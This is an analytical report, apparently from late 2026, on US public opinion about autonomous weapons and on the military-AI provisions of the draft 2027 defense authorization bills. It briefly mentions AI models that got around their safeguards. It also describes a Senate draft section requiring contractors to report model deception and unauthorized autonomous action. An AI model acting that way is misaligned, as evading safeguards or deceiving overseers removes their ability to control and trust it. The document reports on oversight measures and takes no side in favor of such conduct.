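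Organizations that pay for polls usually choose the questions. ARI, which campaigns for limits, and the Reagan Institute, which promotes military strength, could therefore each get results that help its case without falsifying anything.

### When rivals have the weapons

A survey experiment can measure how much context changes people's answers. Researchers randomly give people different versions of a question, so any difference in the average answers beyond chance must come from the version.

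The debate began in 2013, when the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about fully autonomous weapons and found that 55 percent were opposed. Opposition was stronger among soldiers, veterans and their families, and strongest among active-duty troops (Carpenter 2013, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*). The result mattered legally because an old clause in the law of war appeals to the "public conscience", and campaigners argued that autonomous weapons offended it.

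Michael Horowitz, who later presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive to reporters, suspected that Carpenter's question had too little context. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two experiments on Americans. In the first, learning that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons made respondents significantly more supportive of developing them. In the second, people became much more willing to use the weapons in battle when the machines would protect American troops. In a later talk, Horowitz said that once adversaries have the technology, "all of a sudden those morals qualms go away", as The Colgate Maroon-News transcribed it in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

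Carpenter objected in a post titled *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Carpenter and Horowitz were partly measuring different things. A person can think a weapon is wrong and still want it if the enemy has it, as many people do with nuclear weapons. Carpenter's question may be better for a lawyer who wants to know what offends the public conscience, but Horowitz's is better for predicting what voters will tolerate, because they will hear about China.

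Later surveys show how large the effect can be. They are not true experiments, since pollsters asked the same people both questions in a row, and some may have changed their answers because they sensed they were supposed to.

| Survey | Support at first | Support after mention of a rival | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018, AI for warfare | 30% | 45% | +15 |
| Gallup, 2025, AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 53% | +14 |
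| Anderson and colleagues, 2025, more AI in the military | 27% | 38% | +11 |

Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that opposition to AI weapons fell from 48 to 32 percent when Gallup asked about a case where other nations developed them first, turning a plurality against into a majority in favor. The share strongly in favor roughly doubled, to 25 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The Axios headline mentions China, but Gallup's description of the question mentions only other nations.

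### How firm the opposition is

Some opponents of autonomous weapons may object to the weapons' mistakes, others to the lack of anyone to blame, and others to any killing of a person by a machine. Better engineering would satisfy only the first group. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion*, tested all three concerns in an experiment on Americans. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people believed autonomous weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. The experiment found limited evidence that worries about human dignity drove opposition.

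Suppose human-operated drones hit the wrong target in 5 of every 100 strikes. This finding suggests that many Americans who would reject an autonomous drone that errs in 10 of every 100 strikes might accept one that errs in 2. Their opposition could shrink as the technology improves, as could the doubts of Chinese officers who complain about unreliable AI, but it could also grow after a disaster. The public needs accurate error rates, and the Pentagon's testing office, which would help produce them, is losing most of its funding.

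A newer experiment by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. That doesn't contradict Horowitz, because this comparison varied who the enemy was, not whether it had the same weapons.

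In the nine-country survey, people who thought it morally wrong for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept the fully autonomous system. But this belief was almost unrelated to their view of military AI as a whole. General optimism about AI predicted that view far better. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.45 points more support for its military uses, while an extra point of hawkishness went with 0.17 points more.

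People who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, which Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. One explanation they suggest is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous don't want to face a rival that has more of it, but the survey can't show whether that is the reason. The finding is still a reason not to assume that everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast supports limits on weapons.

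### What leaders gain by mentioning China

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI because China might gain an advantage. The polls suggest that this argument works for weapons. A president who says "China is building them" can expect to gain 10 or 15 points of support.

After telling people about the advantage over China, the Reagan Institute's pollsters added that US policy already includes safeguards, such as keeping humans in authority over AI, especially in lethal situations. Opinions did not change. A leader who wants more military AI therefore gains more support by mentioning China than by promising to be careful, and a hawkish official might conclude that safeguards have no political value.

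The rival makes Americans more willing to have the weapons, but none of these surveys asked whether the United States should stop requiring human approval if China did. When a question asks Americans to choose between caution and speed, a large majority choose caution. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In AP-NORC's September poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

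In the ITIF survey, more Republicans were very concerned about other nations using military AI against the United States (55 percent) than about weapons that fire without human involvement (49 percent). Democrats were more often very concerned about the weapons (63 percent) than about other nations (55 percent).

Chinese leaders can make the same argument at home about American drones, and respondents in China were already more favorable to military AI than most of the others in the nine-country survey.

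But a public that wants the weapons because a rival has them may also accept giving them up if the rival does. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested this in August 2025 by giving people arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. The program's report, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes monitoring by a UN agency. Between 60 and 64 percent of people found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that limits could give enemies the upper hand. Even so, 74 percent ended up in favor of the treaty, with no significant difference between the parties.

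These respondents resemble players in the earlier assurance game, who prefer mutual limits to a race but don't want to be the only side limiting itself. They didn't have to explain how inspectors would tell whether a drone was choosing its own targets.

### How much voters care

Even a nearly unanimous opinion can have no effect on policy if people vote on other issues. No major poll seems to rank military AI by itself among the country's problems, so the evidence of how much it matters to voters is indirect.

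AI as a whole ranks low among voters' concerns. Tokenfeed's *AI is eating jobs voters have other things on their mind* describes an Ipsos poll from the midterm campaign in which more than 60 percent of both parties wanted AI regulated and slowed. But when pollsters asked people what was on their minds without prompting them, AI and data centers were not near the top. Military AI is only one part of that topic, so it can hardly rank higher.

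Americans worry about AI weapons roughly as much as they do about other risks from AI. In the ITIF survey, 54 percent were very concerned about weapons that fire without human involvement, compared with 56 percent for misinformation and 53 percent for mass surveillance. But pollsters had read them a list, and it is easy to say you are very concerned about every item on it. In the same survey, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, then at its height, and only 12 percent had heard a lot.

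If 79 percent of voters in a district of 300,000 want a human to make the final decision, that is 237,000 people. If one in 200 of them would change their vote over it, a candidate who opposed them would lose roughly 1,200 votes. That would decide only a very close race, and only if the other candidate took a different position and voters knew about it.

### Do leaders follow voters, or voters leaders?

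Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested whether public opinion affects decisions about war in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020). They presented members of Israel's parliament with a hypothetical crisis and randomly varied the information about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public favored it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied the public. The researchers also asked Israeli and American citizens to choose between invented parties or candidates, and security policy affected their choices about as much as economic policy. So voters might influence policy both by making current politicians fear a backlash and by electing different ones.

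Other experiments had similar results. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found that poll results changed the views of British members of parliament, and Erik Lin-Greenberg found that public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force. This helps explain why advocacy groups pay for polls.

Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009), a study of American opinion from the Second World War to Iraq, supports the opposite view. It found that people mostly take their views on a war from the politicians they already trust. Voters therefore agree across party lines when party leaders agree, and split by party when they don't. A recent example is Biden's 2023 decision to send Ukraine cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that can kill civilians years later. More Democrats backed the decision than opposed it, while most Republicans opposed it.

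The polls on Anthropic seem to fit Berinsky's pattern. Equal shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision, which was close to one of the company's two conditions. Yet among people aware of the dispute, 57 percent of Democrats called penalizing the company an overreach, while 44 percent of Republicans called it necessary and 39 percent an overreach. A Republican could consistently hold both views by believing that the president should set the limit. Still, people who agreed on the principle divided by party only when the question named a company in a fight with a Republican administration.

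Two weeks later, nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). In a poll from the same days, ARI asked what the government should do about a company that refuses such uses. The most popular answer, at 41 percent, was to negotiate safeguards, and only 12 percent would have forced the company to comply. The question combined weapons with domestic surveillance, so the results can't show which of the two refusals people supported. Hegseth kept the designation anyway, but the courts narrowed its effect.

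Berinsky's argument explains the gap over AI targeting less well. By March the military was using AI to find targets in a war that a Republican president had begun, which may have made Republicans more comfortable with such targeting. But Republicans were already more optimistic a year earlier, when 44 percent of them told Gallup that AI would be good for national security, compared with 31 percent of Democrats. Partisans also don't always agree with their leader. Two weeks after Trump called fears about the technology a hoax, 54 percent of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

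Both accounts are probably right about different questions. Voters will mostly follow their party on a specific program associated with a president. Support for the general principle of human control is steadier because the principle isn't yet tied to a party, but that also means nobody is campaigning on it.

### The midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The conflict with Iran and relations with Israel "figured prominently" in the campaign, according to the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026). After the vote, 71 percent of Americans wanted Congress to pass a law ending the conflict with Iran, as Lange (2026) reported in *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump’s Iran war*.

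There is little sign that military AI influenced how people voted. AI came up in some major races, but mainly in arguments over data centers. Neither party had much of an advantage on the issue. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

The election could still affect military AI, because voters angry about a war also change who oversees the Pentagon. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, has said Hegseth should be impeached, and Senate Democrats have proposed restricting money for the war, according to Newsroom America's *Reagan Institute Poll Finds Americans' Confidence in Military Falls to 41 Percent* (2026). Hegseth wrote the strategy that puts speed first, so his departure might matter more than any single rule, though Trump would choose his replacement.

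This is how Tomz and colleagues would expect elections to work, except that voters chose candidates based on an issue other than military AI. A member who won a seat by opposing the Iran war may be readier to ask how the military chose its targets, but voters haven't told that member whether a drone may hunt ships while its signals are jammed.

### Money, campaigns and staff

Industry money reaches politicians more directly than a poll does. Groups tied to AI and cryptocurrency put millions of dollars into competitive races in 2026 to help candidates they expected to support their agendas, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), which reposts a POLITICO article. In the April poll behind that article, 44 percent of Americans said AI was developing too quickly, so a candidate who takes the money risks annoying voters if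 they notice.

Not all of this spending is about weapons, since AI companies have many other reasons to want allies in Washington, such as data centers and state laws on chatbots. The clearest link between political money and military AI is Elon Musk, who spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and now helps direct the Pentagon project that picks technologies for future wars. Musk also runs the country's leading rocket company, so he might have had that influence without the donations.

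Campaigners for limits have less money and rely more on experts and polls. In March, former defense and intelligence officials, including two people linked to ARI, asked Congress to investigate the Anthropic designation. ARI described their letter in its poll announcement, *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Senators introduced several bills on military AI three months later. The timing is consistent with the campaign having influenced them, but the senators could also have been reacting to the Iran war and Trump's June memorandum.

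Company staff can withhold something the Pentagon needs, as Google's employees did in 2018, though in 2026 their briefs changed no known contract.

### Trump's autumn

A president may also change course because of blame that hasn't arrived yet. Trump's language on AI risk did change in the autumn of 2026:

- On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as AP reported.
- On 4 October he announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.
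- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.
- On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Public opinion plausibly influenced Trump's AI policy. In late September, five weeks before the election, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. The firmest rejection of regulation came after the election, when it could no longer lose his party seats that year.

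Causes other than the polls are at least as plausible. Trump had already talked about "standard guardrails" on the way home from Beijing in May, so the word was not new, and "hoax" may have been the exception. Klare attributes the administration's more cautious June orders mainly to events, including models that got around their safeguards and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Trump was also negotiating with Xi that autumn. There are too few statements and too many possible reasons to tell how much of the change came from the polls.

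None of the four statements was about weapons. The closest thing to a military concession was the agreement Bessent described after Shenzhen, that humans should be involved in military decisions. About 8 in 10 Americans want that, but under the loosest interpretation the Pentagon wouldn't have to do anything new.

Officials reportedly planned to keep the Minab investigation secret until after the midterms. If that is true, they did expect voters to care, and responded by hiding the findings. This suggests that although fear of blame can lead a government to prevent future mistakes, it can also lead it to conceal past ones, which is quicker.

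### Which way opinion pushes

American public opinion now puts weak pressure on leaders to keep a person in charge of killing. It does not pressure them to stop building military AI, and the more Americans hear about China's weapons, the more they favor American ones. A president could probably buy all the drones in the 2027 budget request without losing many votes, provided nobody thought the drones were killing people on their own.

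Public opinion pushes hardest against an open announcement. A defense secretary who declared that machines would now decide whom to kill would be defying four-fifths of the country, including most of the president's own party. But the Pentagon can weaken safeguards without an announcement, by shortening a test, widening an exemption or giving an officer more targets to approve per hour. Voters would have to read a directive to find out, and they couldn't if the change were in a secret annex. Public opinion may therefore do more to make officials keep promising a "human in the loop" than to preserve human control in practice.

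Some people who couldn't follow the details used to trust the armed forces to handle them. But the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the military has fallen from 70 percent in 2018 to 41 percent, Seck (2026) reports in *America’s trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows*. When Morning Consult asked who should make decisions about AI, only 22 percent chose the most popular answer, an independent scientific or ethics board, and 14 percent chose the military. Distrust might make voters more willing to support outside checks on the Pentagon, but so far no poll shows that many of them would vote for a candidate because of it.

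## Congress and the defense bill for 2027

Senators who want to limit military AI can try to write limits into the defense authorization act, which Congress passes every year, without waiting for voters to demand them. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, call it one of the few "must-pass" bills, so it can carry AI rules that might never get a vote by themselves. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put bans on some uses of AI into its draft for 2027. The House and Senate released new texts on 8 December, but at the time of writing it was unconfirmed whether the bans had survived.

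### What earlier acts require

The Congressional Research Service and Basumallik and colleagues describe five duties that Congress has already given the Pentagon.

| Act | Section | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 251 | Tell the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and explain why |
| 2025 | 1066 | Report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys |
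| 2026 | 1061 | Tell the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive |
| 2026 | 1533 | Write a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027, and assess its major AI systems by January 2028 |
| 2026 | 1535 | Set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, which must report by 31 January 2027 |

If the Pentagon has finished the rewrite that Trump ordered, under Section 251 the committees should find out within 30 days, even if the public doesn't.

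A waiver notice under section 1061 must be unclassified, though it can have a secret annex. It must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and say how long the Pentagon expects it to last. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require another notice when a waiver runs longer than expected, since the Pentagon could otherwise announce a six-month waiver and keep it for three years.

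The 2025 act also contains a policy statement on keeping human control of nuclear weapons. Such statements express what Congress wants but set no penalty for officials who ignore them. In *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the Center for AI Policy asked Congress to extend the statement to every strategic decision to escalate a war. The center argued that AI might be able to pick a suitable target but "should never decide whether to start a war". According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, much of the rest of the act's AI chapter promotes the technology, for example by ordering work on high-performance AI systems.

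The steering committee has the most ambitious job, which is to write a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system, as DefenseScoop (2025) quotes the bill. This includes AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and the policy must include guardrails that preserve human decision-making. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had done so, though it doesn't have to announce the committee.

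Hegseth wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their release, but the legal deadlines for assessing them fall much later. A model released on 1 January 2027 could be in use for eleven months before the law required anyone to finish assessing it. The assessments also cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a program that a dozen officers used to plan air strikes could go unassessed.

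### The bills of spring 2026

Five proposals by Democrats contributed to the debate on the 2027 act. Most appeared in May and June, but Senator Elissa Slotkin published hers in March.

- *Coons–Reed* would forbid the Pentagon to field many autonomous weapons without set reviews and tests.
- *Kelly–Subramanyam* would forbid weapons whose design prevents a commander from understanding and controlling their use of force.
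- *Slotkin* would forbid AI to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor people in the United States, or to kill without appropriate human judgment.
- *Schiff* would forbid autonomous weapons to act unless a human commander has the final say.
- *Gillibrand* would forbid AI to launch nuclear weapons or choose their targets, domestic surveillance with AI, and most fully autonomous weapons.

The summaries of Schiff's and Gillibrand's bills come partly from Gizmodo and NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

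Most of the disagreement is about exceptions, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares. Coons and Reed would exempt a weapon from some reviews if the defense secretary found it "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, a human supervised it continuously, and Congress raised no objection. In "extraordinary circumstances", Slotkin would let the secretary waive the ban on killing without appropriate human judgment if the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing the same job.

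Slotkin's condition is attractive because it replaces a vague word with a number, but the number is hard to establish. Suppose trained crews attack the wrong object in 5 percent of strikes, and a new drone does so in 3 of 100 trials. A drone with the same error rate as the crews would make three or fewer errors in 100 trials about a quarter of the time. Even if the drone made no errors, testers would need 59 trials to be 95 percent confident that its error rate was below 5 percent. They might have to repeat the tests for a different coast or a new kind of decoy.

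### The Senate committee's framework

According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's Republican majority accepted most of the Coons–Reed bill and large parts of Kelly's into the draft act. These provisions are mainly in section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), with a shorter section 1653 on the human chain of command.

**Human judgment.** Section 1647 repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a second standard, "ultimate human responsibility". Under the definition Just Security quotes, a commander or operator must be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", ensure that it obeys American and international law, and understand the context in which it operates. The Pentagon would also have to sort systems into two risk levels, with a matching level of human judgment for each.

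The bill's clause on intervention and termination requires a system to have a way for people to intervene or stop it, a fail-safe that gives them manual control, and enough monitoring data for them to know what it is doing. This could be the bill's most demanding clause. The hypothetical Navy drone described earlier hunts for up to two hours while jammed, and nobody can supervise it or call it back during that time. If the law requires that people be able to supervise and stop it throughout the flight, the drone is illegal, and so are many of the weapons the Pentagon wants for the Taiwan Strait. But the drone is legal if a timer that ends the hunt counts as a means of termination, in which case the clause adds little to the directive.

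The word "or" in the definition supports the looser reading, but the separate requirements for supervision and monitoring data support the stricter one. Pentagon lawyers would decide first, and they would probably choose the reading that permits the drone's use.

The system must keep a record of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. After a bad strike, investigators could see why the software had classified a building as a depot, but they might not learn how long the approving officer had reviewed the target.

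The bill would make the directive's senior reviews a legal requirement and have the Pentagon's testing office check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. Reviewers would have to consider the risk to "nontargets". Operators would learn to question, override and disengage their systems.

The Pentagon would have to keep an **incident repository**, with reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the drone locked onto a crane truck and broke off at the last second, the Army could learn about it before buying the same software. But the repository might never have included the strike on the school in Minab. If Maven passed on an old database entry as its designers intended, the software didn't fail. Just Security notes that few of the proposals specifically require anyone to report harm to civilians.

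Section 1647 has the same three prohibitions as Slotkin's bill, but without the waiver. The ban on killing without human judgment still depends on what is "appropriate", and the ban on domestic surveillance covers only certain activities. The nuclear ban is absolute and forbids AI to make any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

A bipartisan group led by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had sought the nuclear ban since 2023. The ban would outlaw a system that fires automatically if it loses contact with the president. It would still allow software to report an incoming attack, recommend a response and pick the cities or silos to hit, as long as a person gave the order. Gillibrand also wanted to keep AI out of nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out. Like the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima, the ban covers only the final order to fire,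 so a president could still act on a false warning.

The framework is also meant to promote the weapons it regulates. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and Section 1641 of the Senate draft concerns the use of AI agents "at scale and speed". Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* already describes a policy of "maximizing autonomy" in its opening lines, so this goal was not a Republican addition to a Democratic bill. A program manager who wants a drone approved quickly and a tester who wants six more months could each cite a different part of the law.

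A less noticed part of the draft, section 1634, would require some AI contractors to report "materially concerning model behavior" to the government, including deception and unauthorized autonomous action. It would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts if they or their model suppliers spend heavily on AI research. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, and the defense secretary would then have seven days to tell Congress. The Pentagon could still use a model after a bad report, but it could not easily claim that nobody had known about the problem.

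### The House would cover more software and leave more to the Pentagon

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill on 5 June, the day Trump signed the memorandum ordering a new directive. Section 1524, a provision by Representative Sara Jacobs (D-California), would give the Pentagon a year to update the directive and extend it to AI that people use to plan operations, develop targets, match weapons to them or recommend attacks.

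In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change". Planning a strike normally involves many people with different expertise, who check each other's work. Software may consider the same factors, but Clark says it is almost impossible to understand how the software reached its decision.

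The House wording would extend the directive to software like Maven and to cases like the earlier example, in which an officer approved thirty launchers with one click. The Senate's section 1647 also covers AI used in targeting, but the House wording expressly names planning and the choice of weapons.

| | Senate committee draft | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed rules | Congress, in section 1647 | The Pentagon, under section 1524 |
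| Software covered | AI used in targeting | AI that supports or influences decisions to use force, including planning |
| Human control | A definition of "ultimate human responsibility" | A requirement to identify the responsible commanders or operators |
| Failures | A repository of incidents | A program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities, section 1502 |

The House bill lists topics that the new directive must address, such as testing, human intervention and keeping records that auditors can follow. It lets the Pentagon decide what the rules say, so the Pentagon could comply by writing a weak rule on every topic. The Senate draft makes that harder, though the word "appropriate" still gives the Pentagon a lot of freedom.

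Another House provision, section 1089, directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to write doctrine for deploying uncrewed autonomous systems. Its only safeguard is that their use must comply with safety and legal requirements.

### The texts of 8 December

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language, based on its own June draft and the bill the House passed on 22 July. The House text came out that day as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The two chambers had not settled everything, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) describes their texts as separate versions.

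The sections of the House text that clearly address autonomy are about building and testing it. Section 226 sets "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed ships, and section 241 calls for a plan and report on drone-centered reconnaissance and autonomous capabilities. Section 212 deals with deputy directors for the Pentagon's testing office, which suggests Congress still cares about the office after Hegseth's cuts.

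| Provision | Section in the earlier bills | Status in the 8 December texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility, means to intervene, targeting records, incident repository | Senate 1647 | Unconfirmed |
| Ban on AI deciding a nuclear launch | Senate 1647 | Unconfirmed |
| Accountable human chain of command | Senate 1653 | Unconfirmed |
| Wider Directive 3000.09 | House 1524 | Unconfirmed |
| Reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities | House 1502 | Unconfirmed |
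| A faster alternative route for testing some weapons | Senate 211 | In the House text as section 218 |

The last row shows why the old section numbers are unreliable for searching the new texts: negotiators renumber the sections they keep. That section's title mentions only improving an "alternative" test pathway, which is presumably meant to be faster. It is unconfirmed whether the remaining differences between the chambers involve AI.

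Reed, the Senate committee's top Democrat, released its negotiated text with the Republican chairman, Roger Wicker. Reed also co-wrote the AI framework, so the framework had a powerful supporter in the talks. His support makes it more likely that some of the framework survived, but doesn't show which clauses did.

### Who wanted what

Section 1647 had support from both parties. Democrats wrote it, and Republicans put it in the committee's draft, which passed 18 to 9. Kelly voted against the draft. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that he objected to the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and to Trump's defiance of Congress over Iran. Section 1649, a separate study of whether AI erodes soldiers' skills, came from Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican.

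Outside Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praised the Senate draft and faulted the House for not strengthening human oversight. ARI does not oppose AI weapons, and its director, Eric Gastfriend, complained that an early House draft did too little to "supercharge adoption of AI where it can be beneficial", according to the group. In October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) also urged Congress to keep strong limits in the final act.

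It is harder to say who wanted the limits dropped. The clearest sign of resistance is the House Armed Services Committee's preference for leaving the details to the Pentagon. Its one-page summary of the bill, *FY27 NDAA*, says the bill will carry out Trump's priorities and accelerate autonomous systems, and mentions no limit on AI. Trump's June memorandum is another sign, because a detailed statute would restrict what its new directive could say. But a House member could also have a better reason to prefer flexible rules, since nobody knows what the weapons of 2030 will need.

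### What a statute adds

Under Kelly's provision, the Pentagon could not abolish the senior reviews or the incident reports without going back to Congress. It could still rewrite the directive, and it could still let a weapon fire without anyone approving the shot if it judged the human role "appropriate". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore overstate the provision's reach when they write that it would effectively override Trump's order by blocking the removal of humans from the kill chain.

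A statute would also prevent Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board from waiving the rules. Program managers who want to skip a test can currently ask the board, but if section 1647 became law, they would have to persuade Congress instead. This change is modest on paper but might matter more in practice than the new definition of responsibility.

Waivers remain a weak point. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft doesn't directly address the directive's existing waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether that waiver would survive. If it did, the Pentagon could skip the legally required reviews in a war, when mistakes are most likely. A ban on all waivers might lead officials to call an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous to avoid review. A sensible compromise would let the secretary waive a review for 90 days and require a vote of Congress for any extension.

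The objection that law is too slow has some force. William Bender, a retired Air Force general and the service's former chief information officer, supports oversight but worries about "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as AI improves. A rule based on the errors of today's software could keep a better weapon out of use. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to review them. Congress takes up the defense act every year anyway, so it can correct it sooner than most laws. But a rule that expires will lapse if Congress does nothing, which helps the rule's opponents.

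The slowness of lawmaking matters least for the nuclear ban. The United States would not want a machine to decide on its own to start a nuclear war, however much software improved, so Congress can safely write that ban without an expiry date.

A more serious weakness is that none of the bills limits how fast an army may attack. Just Security cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to Maven's work in sending more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of about one target every three minutes. Under section 1647, each strike could have a responsible commander, a complete record and a trained operator, yet the people involved could still be too rushed to notice that a depot had become a school. Congress could require a minimum review, such as checking a new image of every fixed target,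 but commanders would resist any rule that slowed a campaign.

### The five questions for section 1647

If the section becomes law, it would bind the Defense Department but not the CIA or foreign armies. An American president therefore could not offer it to Xi as a limit on China.

The bill bars AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, carrying out certain domestic surveillance, or killing without appropriate human judgment. It might also ban weapons that people can't supervise or stop, depending on how the Pentagon interprets the definition.

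The Pentagon's reviewers and testing office do most of the checking. Congress can demand their records and cut off funding, which the directive alone doesn't equip it to do, but it depends on officials to report honestly. A foreign civilian whose family died in a strike probably couldn't enforce the section in an American court.

The nuclear ban takes away nothing the United States is known to want. The reviews and records require time and money. How much the bill limits the military depends on whether its clause on intervention grounds drones that have been jammed. If it does, Congress will have asked the Pentagon to give up weapons it values while China remains free to build them.

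Section 1647 has not yet been tested under pressure. Hegseth's cuts to the civilian protection teams are a bad precedent because they required no change in the law. A secretary could similarly keep every review that Section 1647 requires but leave too few people to carry them out.
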